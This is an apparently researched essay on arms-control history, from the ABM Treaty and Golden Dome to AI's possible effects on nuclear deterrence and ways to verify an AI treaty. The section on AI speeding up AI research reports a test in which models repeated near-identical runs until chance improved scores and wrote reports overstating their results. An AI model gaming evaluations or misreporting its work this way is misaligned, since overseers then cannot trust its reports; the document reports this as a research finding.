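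The broad reading has some basis in the treaty's wording, and Maurer calls the negotiating record ambiguous. But the broad reading would have made the ban on space weapons almost pointless by allowing tests of the most promising designs. Opponents also objected that it contradicted what the Nixon administration had told the Senate while it was considering the treaty in 1972.

Neither reading was tried in practice, because the new weapons did not work and were too immature to be worth testing in the ways the two sides disputed. This is at least partly why the treaty was still in force when Reagan left office. An AI treaty that listed today's training methods would invite the same dispute over the word "currently", and new training methods can be ready for use within months.

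### The treaty and the later cuts

Reagan's programme also provides the best evidence that limits on defences helped governments to cut offensive weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed eliminating their nuclear missiles. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on confining the Strategic Defense Initiative to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. Soviet leaders evidently did not want to give up missiles while the United States was free to build defences against those that remained. Supporters of disarmament had this connection in mind when they embraced the treaty in the 1980s.

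The cuts came soon afterwards, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. The main ones were agreed in START I in 1991, and by January 2003 the two countries had less than half as many deployed strategic warheads as in 1989. But the Soviet Union had also collapsed, and Edelman argues that the end of the ideological conflict made it relatively easy to cap and then cut the two arsenals. The cuts also continued without the ABM Treaty. In May 2002, after the United States had given notice of withdrawal but before it withdrew, Presidents Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012.

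Edelman calls these the largest numerical reductions of any nuclear arms treaty, but Kristensen and Kile find that none of the cuts the Bush administration proposed was new compared with a 1994 review, and that the administration had extended the timetable. The United States would also store many of the warheads instead of destroying them. Kristensen and Kile expected that by 2012 the country would have more than three warheads in reserve for every one deployed.

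The Moscow Treaty shows that two governments on fairly good terms could agree to reduce deployed weapons without limits on defences. It is much weaker evidence about the 1980s, when relations were hostile and the American programme aimed to stop a full Soviet attack. The ABM Treaty probably made cuts easier for Soviet leaders to accept during the rivalry and mattered less afterwards.

### The American withdrawal and what followed

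By the late 1990s, many of the Americans who had valued the treaty for the advantage it gave them thought that missile defences were ready for serious testing. They also had a new reason to want them, because North Korea had tested a long-range missile in August 1998 and American officials worried about Iraq and Iran as well. President Clinton asked Russia to amend the treaty to permit a small national defence, and Russia refused. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect in June 2002.

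Maurer regards the American withdrawal as the natural result of the 1972 bargain, because the treaty had held back Soviet and Russian defences while American research continued. This slightly overstates how similar Laird's and Bush's aims were, since Laird had wanted defences against the Soviet Union and China, whereas Bush wanted protection from a few missiles launched by a much weaker state. But the clause that Laird and his allies had insisted on let the United States leave legally when its interests changed.

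Russia's rejection of START II is the event most closely connected to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, though critics sometimes blame the withdrawal for every unwelcome development after June 2002. START II, a 1993 agreement that had not yet entered into force, would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia responded by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II. In August it decided to stop dismantling the SS-18, a missile with ten warheads, and to keep it until 2016.

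By Kristensen and Kile's count, Russia had 2,916 warheads on land-based missiles in January 2003, and 2,544 of them, or 87%, were on the types that START II would have banned. Russia had other reasons to keep these missiles. Old missiles cost less than new ones, and its submarine fleet was in such poor condition that it had sent no missile submarines on patrol in 2002. The number of these missiles fell anyway. *Russian nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimates the SS-18 force at 34 missiles, down from 138 in 2003.

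In a speech in March 2018, Putin linked Russia's new delivery systems to the American withdrawal from the treaty and presented several of them as an answer to American missile defences. One was Avangard, a glide vehicle that an ordinary missile carries to high speed and that then manoeuvres towards its target, which makes it hard to intercept. Putin had an interest in blaming Washington, but a weapon designed to evade interceptors is what McNamara's theory of action and reaction would predict. However, the deployment is much smaller than the theory would predict. *Russian nuclear weapons 2025* counts twelve Avangard missiles with one warhead each, whereas planners in 1972 feared thousands of extra warheads. One explanation is that the American defence was also small and could not have stopped a large Russian attack.

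A small defence matters more to a country with a small arsenal. Kristensen and Kile estimated that China had 282 strategic warheads in 2003. A hundred perfect interceptors could have stopped 2% of Russia's strategic warheads but 35% of China's, even on the generous assumption that every Chinese warhead could reach the United States. China therefore had reason to expand its arsenal. But the sharpest growth came almost two decades after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. In 2021 Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official whom Edelman quotes, said that the Chinese build-up had accelerated in the past year, with a "massive increase" in silo-based missiles. By then China was much richer and on worse terms with the United States, and it might have built a larger arsenal even if the treaty had survived.

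The causal link to the withdrawal is weakest for New START. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, eight years after the ABM Treaty ended, and it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each bomber as one. In 2021 they extended it by five years, the most its terms allowed. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

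Edelman attributes the wider decline of arms control to the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles to more countries, the quarrel between Russia and the West, Russian cheating and the rise of China. He served in the Bush administration, which left the ABM Treaty, so he may be inclined to play down the effect of leaving. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains the failure to replace New START more directly. Edelman's own account suggests one way the withdrawal still mattered. In 2005 Russia's defence minister complained to Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, about the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Rumsfeld joked that Russia would have to leave that treaty first, since the United States had already left the ABM Treaty. The United States left the intermediate-range treaty in 2019, after years of Russian violations.

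### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the largest American attempt at missile defence since Reagan's, is still mostly a plan. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China, but the programme's first goal is much narrower. On 17 September 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, said that by 2028 it would connect existing systems to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add directed-energy weapons and other new technology. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes this as the first public account of how the Pentagon would carry out Trump's order.

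Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system that fully met the order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The two figures describe different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on its design. The budget office thinks the interceptors in orbit, the most expensive part, could alone cost more than $700 billion, and Guetlein has said he will drop them if he cannot make them affordable, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian summary of a Bloomberg report.

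The ABM Treaty would have barred the United States from testing such interceptors, which it now plans to flight-test from 2027. In August Guetlein announced that all twelve companies in the competition had passed its first milestone. But on 30 November Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had removed five of them from parts of the competition for performing poorly at that milestone. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* lists SpaceX among those that lost the software work, though the company is still competing to build the hardware.

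A lack of money may limit Golden Dome before any treaty does, as it did with Safeguard. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Congress had appropriated about $22.9 billion by April 2026. Trump has asked for another $18 billion through a special budget bill that the Senate majority leader thinks is unlikely to pass. Democrats, who have doubts about the project, take control of Congress in January.

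China's build-up and Russia's work on Avangard began before Golden Dome, so it cannot have started them, but it could still make each of them larger. According to War on the Rocks, there is no prospect of a shield that could stop a major Russian or Chinese attack. Even a limited shield faces a hard task, since an unauthorised launch by one Russian submarine could involve about 100 warheads. But Russian and Chinese planners have to decide now what to build for the late 2030s. If they assume the worst plausible case, as McNamara said planners must, they will prepare for the shield Trump ordered rather than the smaller one Guetlein is building.

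## Whether AI leaves nuclear rivals vulnerable to each other

The ABM Treaty depended on the fact that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could escape nuclear retaliation, and on both governments' willingness to remain vulnerable. AI could make escape possible by helping a state find its rival's hidden missiles, shoot down the ones that survive an attack, or block the order to launch them. Even while retaliation remained inescapable, AI could make governments unwilling to stay vulnerable if they came to believe that they would soon be able to escape it.

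### Fearon's case that the nuclear balance will hold

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even superintelligence would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all the rival's weapons or a near-perfect defence against any that survived. Fearon thinks the rival could prevent both, often with simple equipment and without advanced AI of its own.

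Fearon starts with things that no intelligence could do. AI cannot break the laws of physics or predict a coin toss that a general makes in private to choose between two routes. It also cannot reliably estimate the chance of success of an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. An airline can test new software on real flights and correct its mistakes, but a state gets only one attempt at disarming its rival. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed to find every weapon at once may be impossible for any computer.

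Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar conclusion in a March 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours. They are less certain than Fearon, and Winter-Levy would not go as far as Geist.

Fearon treats AI as a tool that obeys its owner. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims, and no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a country's nuclear forces.

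He expects the worst effects to come from small groups instead. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious germ, at least one of the world's eight billion people would try. Terrorists have struggled to produce and spread biological weapons in quantity, but a germ that spread by itself would remove much of that difficulty. AI could also make propaganda so effective that people trusted each other too little to act together as a society. The United States and China might cooperate against AI-assisted terrorism, much as Washington and Moscow did against the spread of nuclear weapons. A treaty of that kind would keep dangerous abilities away from third parties and would not depend on either state being vulnerable to the other.

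### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy, because seawater blocks radar and nearly everything else that could reveal them from a distance. Navies rely mainly on sound to find them, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided. AI might make them easier to find by combining faint clues, such as weak sonar echoes, the disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface.

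*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the fullest version of the opposing case. Large groups of radar satellites would look for submarine wakes, and satellites with lasers would search for stationary submarines. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. Pimpale acknowledges that radar detects wakes only in certain conditions, and that the lasers need clear weather and reach only about 200 metres deep.

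Winter-Levy doubts that anyone could keep enough drones at sea to track submarines, since most have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. A rival could sabotage sensors near its coast, jam them, or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It could also keep its submarines in waters it controls. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States in Lake Superior, where no enemy navy could follow.

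The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60% chance of sinking all ten, and would need a 99% chance against each to raise that to 90%. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be catastrophic. The chances may not be independent, since one breakthrough could expose the whole fleet and one undetected trick could hide it.

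The Cold War offers some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, so a country can stay vulnerable for years. But the United States never became confident enough to try a disarming strike.

Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. Pimpale thinks they could be in danger by the mid-2030s, but cites no case of anyone following a modern missile submarine through a whole patrol. A navy could test the claim by hunting its own submarines with every sensor it has while their crews used decoys and tried to hide.

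### Following mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, and the trucks look more vulnerable to AI than submarines do. Intelligence agencies already collect more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than their analysts can study. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so a model could learn to recognise them from plenty of images. Drivers have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but radar satellites can image the ground in both conditions.

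Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, it can move before a missile arrives. A missile takes nearly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In 30 minutes, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Pimpale points out that a submarine could fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would cut the area to about 310 square kilometres. Doubling the truck's speed would quadruple that area to about 1,260 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would reduce all these figures, and an attacker that could track the truck and steer the missile throughout its flight would hardly need to search.

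Most of the countermeasures are cheap. A country can cover long stretches of road with netting, hide launchers in tunnels and build dummy trucks that behave like real ones. In a crisis it could attack the satellites, though that might start the war it was trying to prevent. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect methods of finding launchers and methods of hiding them to keep improving in response to each other, and they do not claim that hiding will always stay ahead.

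A country could measure how vulnerable its truck-mounted nuclear missiles are by tracking its own launch trucks with radar satellites for several weeks, with dummies among them, and recording how often and for how long it lost track of each one. The results would matter much more to Russia and China than to the United States, which has no nuclear missiles on trucks. If a treaty limited radar satellites, the United States would therefore give up some of its ability to track other countries' launchers and gain very little protection for its own forces.

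### Shooting down what survives

An attacker's missile defence only has to stop the weapons that survive its first strike. Better searching and an imperfect defence could therefore together prevent nearly all retaliation, even if neither could do so alone. In the earlier example of two rivals with 5,000 warheads each, 500 survived a first strike and 500 interceptors stopped 400 of them. If AI helped the attacker find more of the hidden weapons, so that only 50 survived, the attacker could fire ten interceptors at each and, on paper, stop nearly all of them.

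Decoys would restore much of the danger. If each of the 50 warheads travelled with nine decoys that the interceptors could not tell from it, the defender would face 500 objects with one interceptor for each. If 80% of interceptors hit their targets, about ten warheads would arrive.

AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on a rival's decoys, which the rival has good reason to hide. Winter-Levy adds that a country could stage misleading missile tests to spoil the data. It could also use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, or small nuclear devices that a desperate state might smuggle into its rival's cities.

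Pimpale's reply is about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender loses any spending contest. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s for the state that leads in AI, and illustrates the effect with interceptors at $100,000, which would require a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would bring an interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the missile's owner could regain the advantage by adding cheap decoys.

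The tenfold cut in costs is doubtful. Pimpale bases it partly on the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31% and 51% of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research and administration. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three, so the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale gives a reason to expect some saving there, since certain satellite parts that sell for over $100,000 contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Analysts can check whether costs are falling as forecast by tracking the prices that armed forces pay for interceptors and satellites over the next few years. Finding out whether the interceptors work would require a test against many missiles at once, with decoys the defenders had never seen.

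### Disabling command systems

A state could try to stop its rival from launching missiles, instead of destroying them, by attacking the rival's command networks. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible danger from AI but also the most uncertain, because nobody outside a few governments knows how vulnerable these networks are. Pimpale thinks AI probably could not take over a rival's warning system. But the ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws suggests that AI could confuse the system, delay it or make officers doubt what they saw.

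The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Fearon recommends stricter air-gapping (keeping computers physically disconnected from other networks) and printed tables of random codes, which no intruder could read remotely.

An attacker would also struggle to know whether its malware worked. Testing it on the real network would risk discovery, and the target might take the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete intelligence. Breaking the network would usually only delay retaliation, because the weapons would still exist. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the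 Soviet Union built its Perimeter system so that it could also retaliate after such an attack.

Governments can test whether AI could break into their command systems by having their own best models attack copies of those systems. If the models repeatedly got in, that would be strong evidence against Fearon's confidence in air gaps. Failure would be less conclusive, because a rival might have a better model or a spy inside.

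### Whether a lead in AI could itself be decisive

Fearon uses the example of North Korea to argue that a state that led in AI would struggle to dominate its nuclear rivals through wealth or better conventional weapons without disarming them. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still cannot make it do what they want on the issues it cares about most.

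Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The richer side can lose if it cares less about what is at stake, so nuclear deterrence protects a state's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize territory that its rival would not risk a nuclear war to keep. A lead in AI could therefore be very valuable without being decisive.

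The outcome of a nuclear standoff depends partly on how much damage a leader is willing to accept. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons is nearly useless, because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. If AI allowed the United States to destroy 295 of an opponent's 300 weapons, most academics would say the opponent still had a deterrent, but an American president might be readier to threaten war.

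Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI produces a military advantage and how fast rivals adapt. Filling the ocean with sensors or building a national missile defence would take years and be visible to rivals, as building radars was in 1972. But a state that used AI to analyse pictures it already had might learn where its rival's launchers were without building anything new, so the rival would not know that it needed to respond.

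### When AI speeds up AI research

The argument that a lead could become decisive relies on each model helping to build the next. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months and each later one takes a third less time than the one before. The second would take eight months, the third just over five, and an unlimited number would fit into 36 months. Real research would hit physical limits first. If the remaining problems got harder as fast as the models improved, each model would take as long as the last and development would not speed up.

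AI is already speeding up AI development to some extent. METR, an American non-profit that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On that estimate, scores would have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

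Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The company as a whole was moving about twice as fast, so either staff were overestimating their gains or much of the saved effort did not turn into better models. METR saw no major bottleneck to further progress. But in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

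Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic believed they had not reached.

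A test by the research group Epoch AI shows how much AI research still depended on people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on a graphics chip and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous measure that ignored how slow its method was. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced better scores, and their reports made the results look better than they were. Two newer models that apparently remembered the human method from their training data also failed to match it.

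The two findings are compatible because METR measured a company in which people choose the questions and AI does more and more of the work, while Epoch AI measured what models could do alone on one problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an intermediate case. Between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents could complete rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but people remained central to the research. AI is therefore speeding up its own development, but the evidence does not show that it can keep doing so without people.

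Faster progress does not by itself make a lead permanent. If China is eight months behind, as McGuire estimates, and gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same point, it stays eight months behind. At 1.9 times the old speed, eight months of progress equals about 15 months at the old rate. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to disarm its rival or stop the rival's AI programme within those eight months, while factories, armies and political leaders still moved at ordinary speed. The rival could also shorten the gap through theft.

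Repeating Epoch AI's test with new human methods would show when models can do the whole job. A lasting monopoly would also require the gap between the leading state and its nearest rival, measured in months, to keep growing. Comparing public models cannot settle whether it is growing, because companies keep their best models private.

### What a lasting monopoly would do to a treaty

Daley doubts that a race for a lasting monopoly offers any basis for restraint, and gives three conditions for two states to want to warn each other about large training runs. Both must expect AI development to continue, neither can expect a small lead to become permanent, and the cost of an emergency effort to catch up must outweigh the benefit of secrecy. If one side expected to win permanently, the other would still welcome warnings but could not make the leader agree to exchange them, and an inspection system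 could not create the missing common interest.

Either possibility presents an obstacle to an AI version of the ABM Treaty. If Fearon is right, the two sides will stay vulnerable to each other, as they were in 1972, so restraint is possible. But they also have less to fear from losing the race, and Fearon uses the same argument to oppose panic and costly policies. If a lead would be decisive, both sides have much more reason to want a treaty, but whichever expects to win has a reason to refuse it. Conditions for a treaty may be best when both governments think a lead could be decisive and neither is confident of having it.

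### Fear of losing the deterrent

Governments act on what they believe about AI, and they will probably have to act before anyone knows whether Fearon is right. In the earlier example, a state with 5,000 warheads expected a tenth of them to survive a first strike. If its planners came to believe that AI would help the rival find more of them, so that only a twentieth would survive, they would want 10,000 warheads to keep the same 500 survivors, even if the rival's AI could not actually find any.

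Pimpale expects frightened states to build more weapons and shorten their decision times. They might rely more on launching when their sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. That protects missiles from a first strike but gives officers less time to discover that a sensor was wrong. Winter-Levy adds that trucks carrying nuclear weapons have more accidents when they move faster, and that a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide whether to launch. These steps can all preserve a deterrent while making an accidental war more likely.

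A frightened state might also attack its rival's AI projects, the response MAIM relies on. Karl Mueller of RAND, whose chapter accompanies Fearon's, stresses that leaders may attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. Rendall and colleagues likewise think unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. They add that AI is hard to count and measure, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude it was the stronger side.

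The Arms Control Association reports that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in their deterrents. AI is only one possible reason, alongside Golden Dome and older rivalries. The clearest sign that fear of AI was responsible would be measures against specific threats AI might pose, such as more dummy launchers, missile submarines kept closer to home, or orders that let commanders fire without contact with the capital.

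## Whether compliance could be verified

A government that fears for its deterrent will want proof that its rival is complying with an AI treaty. The satellites that checked compliance with the ABM Treaty could detect launchers and radars, but no satellite can show what the chips inside a data centre are computing. Inspectors have to enter the building or install equipment there to find out, and they may also learn commercial and military secrets.

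### Proof and secrecy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states sign so few arms treaties because inspectors who see enough to prove compliance also see things that would help their own country in a war or an arms race. The fear of cheating cannot by itself explain this, since a state can always prove that it is not cheating by letting in enough inspectors.

Monitoring must therefore be good enough that cheating isn't worthwhile, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

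The payoffs used earlier for sabotage give a simplified version of the argument. A kept agreement is worth 4, and cheating is worth 5 if undetected and 2 if detected. Cheating is therefore worth less than complying if monitoring detects it with a probability d above one-third. Suppose closer monitoring also reveals more secrets, so that breaking the agreement is worth 2 + 3d to the inspecting state. That is less than 4 if d is below two-thirds, so any level of monitoring between one-third and two-thirds will support an agreement. But if the secrets are more valuable, so that breaking the agreement is worth 2 + 8d, d has to be below one-quarter, and no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

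Higher stakes also make agreement harder. If a lead in AI is decisive, so that undetected cheating is worth 8, monitoring has to catch more than two-thirds of it. For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman think a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, under which a few hidden weapons would matter more. But they also conclude that if inspections revealed no secrets, two states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

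A government may obstruct inspections to protect other secrets, and its obstruction can be mistaken for cheating. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

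*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rule, already used in nuclear non-proliferation, that treats a refusal to cooperate as evidence of cheating. This rule would be a problem in an AI treaty because a government that kept inspectors out of a data centre might be hiding a forbidden training run or protecting lawful intelligence work in the same building.

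The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides eventually agreed on more limited ones. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Much of the research on AI verification aims to develop a similar device, which would confirm one fact about a data centre without revealing anything else.

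### Silos, fermenters and data centres

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone", which they define using two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
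|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Missile silos | Warships |
| Military use hard to recognise | Plants that make nuclear fuel | Biotechnology and AI models |

Daley borrows a comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo stays in one place and doesn't look like anything in the civilian economy. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspection system, although governments also disagreed over export controls and biodefence research.

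Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between the two, depending on what the inspector wants to know. Checking whether a site contains 50,000 advanced chips is much like counting silos, since the building is large and few companies own anything like it. Finding out what the chips are doing is closer to the question about the fermenter. The same cluster might run a chatbot in the morning and analyse intercepted messages in the afternoon, and an inspector would have to look at the work itself to tell them apart.

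The trade-off may also differ between China and the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a closed state whose armed forces own the sites than for an open one where private companies own them. That suggests China would have more to fear from inspectors. But the United States is ahead in AI, so its companies may have more worth stealing.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear verification has a better record than its reputation suggests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examined agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure and had detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

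The record covers only known violations, so it would omit any that nobody discovered. Weaker verification systems did fail. Early inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty focused on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites. Such sites are also the weak point of most plans for verifying limits on AI.

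Baker thinks the main difficulties of checking AI chips would, with enough preparation, be no worse than those nuclear inspectors overcame. Nearly every country has disclosed where its civilian nuclear sites are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. But this conclusion depends on engineers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and on governments limiting the rules to large-scale training.

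Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that AI specialists often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons. An AI treaty between the United States and China would need elements of both, because each government would have to supervise its own companies and then convince the other that it had done so. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the second task out of their study of enforcement.

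### A monitoring scheme, step by step

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, that it follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no large data centres they don't know about. A cheater would look for the weakest check, so strong checks on one task cannot make up for weak checks on another.

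The table sets out the steps of a possible scheme. The entries on leaks are mostly inferences from how each method works.

| Step | What it can detect | What it may leak | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production records and inventories | New chips that never reach a declared site | A country's computing capacity and companies' orders | Companies keep records, but governments share no register |
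| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared sites | Location, size and power use | Satellites work now; rivals do not exchange electricity records |
| Declarations of data centres | Gaps between a government's list and other evidence | A list of targets for an attack | Governments could start at once |
| Tamper-evident logs | Undeclared work at known sites | Work schedules, and possibly models and data | Limited tools for single chips; designs for whole clusters |
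| Re-running declared work | False descriptions of a training run | Code and data, unless the equipment protects them | Designs and early tests |
| On-site inspections | Missing chips, altered equipment, and chips running when they should be off | Security, layout and other work at the site | Long practice with nuclear sites, none under an AI treaty |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any violation, if the right person talks | Whatever the source knows | Available now, with uncertain results |

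A scheme for counting chips would start at the factory because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors and does most of the specialised packaging. Three companies make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip and track it to a declared data centre.

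Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the remainder, and the others belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the total, or about three million chips, to specific buildings, although it was looking only for the largest sites. A treaty would need every government to declare the rest, and inspectors would then have to explain any difference between the declarations and the factory records.

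The best outward sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers that normally serve much larger buildings. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

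Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which use a lot of power day and night. But so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines, and American officials have identified 137 such mines in their own country. Inspectors could therefore use the records to choose which sites to inspect, but not to establish what was inside them. A foreign government would also need the local power company to cooperate, which it can't expect without an agreement.

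Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need a record of what the chips do. One way to get it is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can produce a signed statement about the software running there. An outsider can check the statement without seeing the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's version on the H100 the most relevant to AI treaties, but finds it better suited to checking a single chip than a full training run, which uses thousands.

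Chips that report their own use could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of it, according to Baker and colleagues, but both sides would have to trust whoever made the chips. American and Chinese inspectors might each doubt a statement signed by a chip from the other country.

A second approach puts the recorder outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that both sides could later check it against the owner's declarations. The proposal is a schematic design and does not address undeclared chips. Companies could add some versions of external devices to the chips they already own.

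One way to check whether a log is true is to repeat part of the declared work and see whether it gives the same result. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side provide computers it trusts, so that neither has to trust the other's chips. Both sets of computers would repeat the work, and the two sides would compare the results under controls that kept the underlying data confidential.

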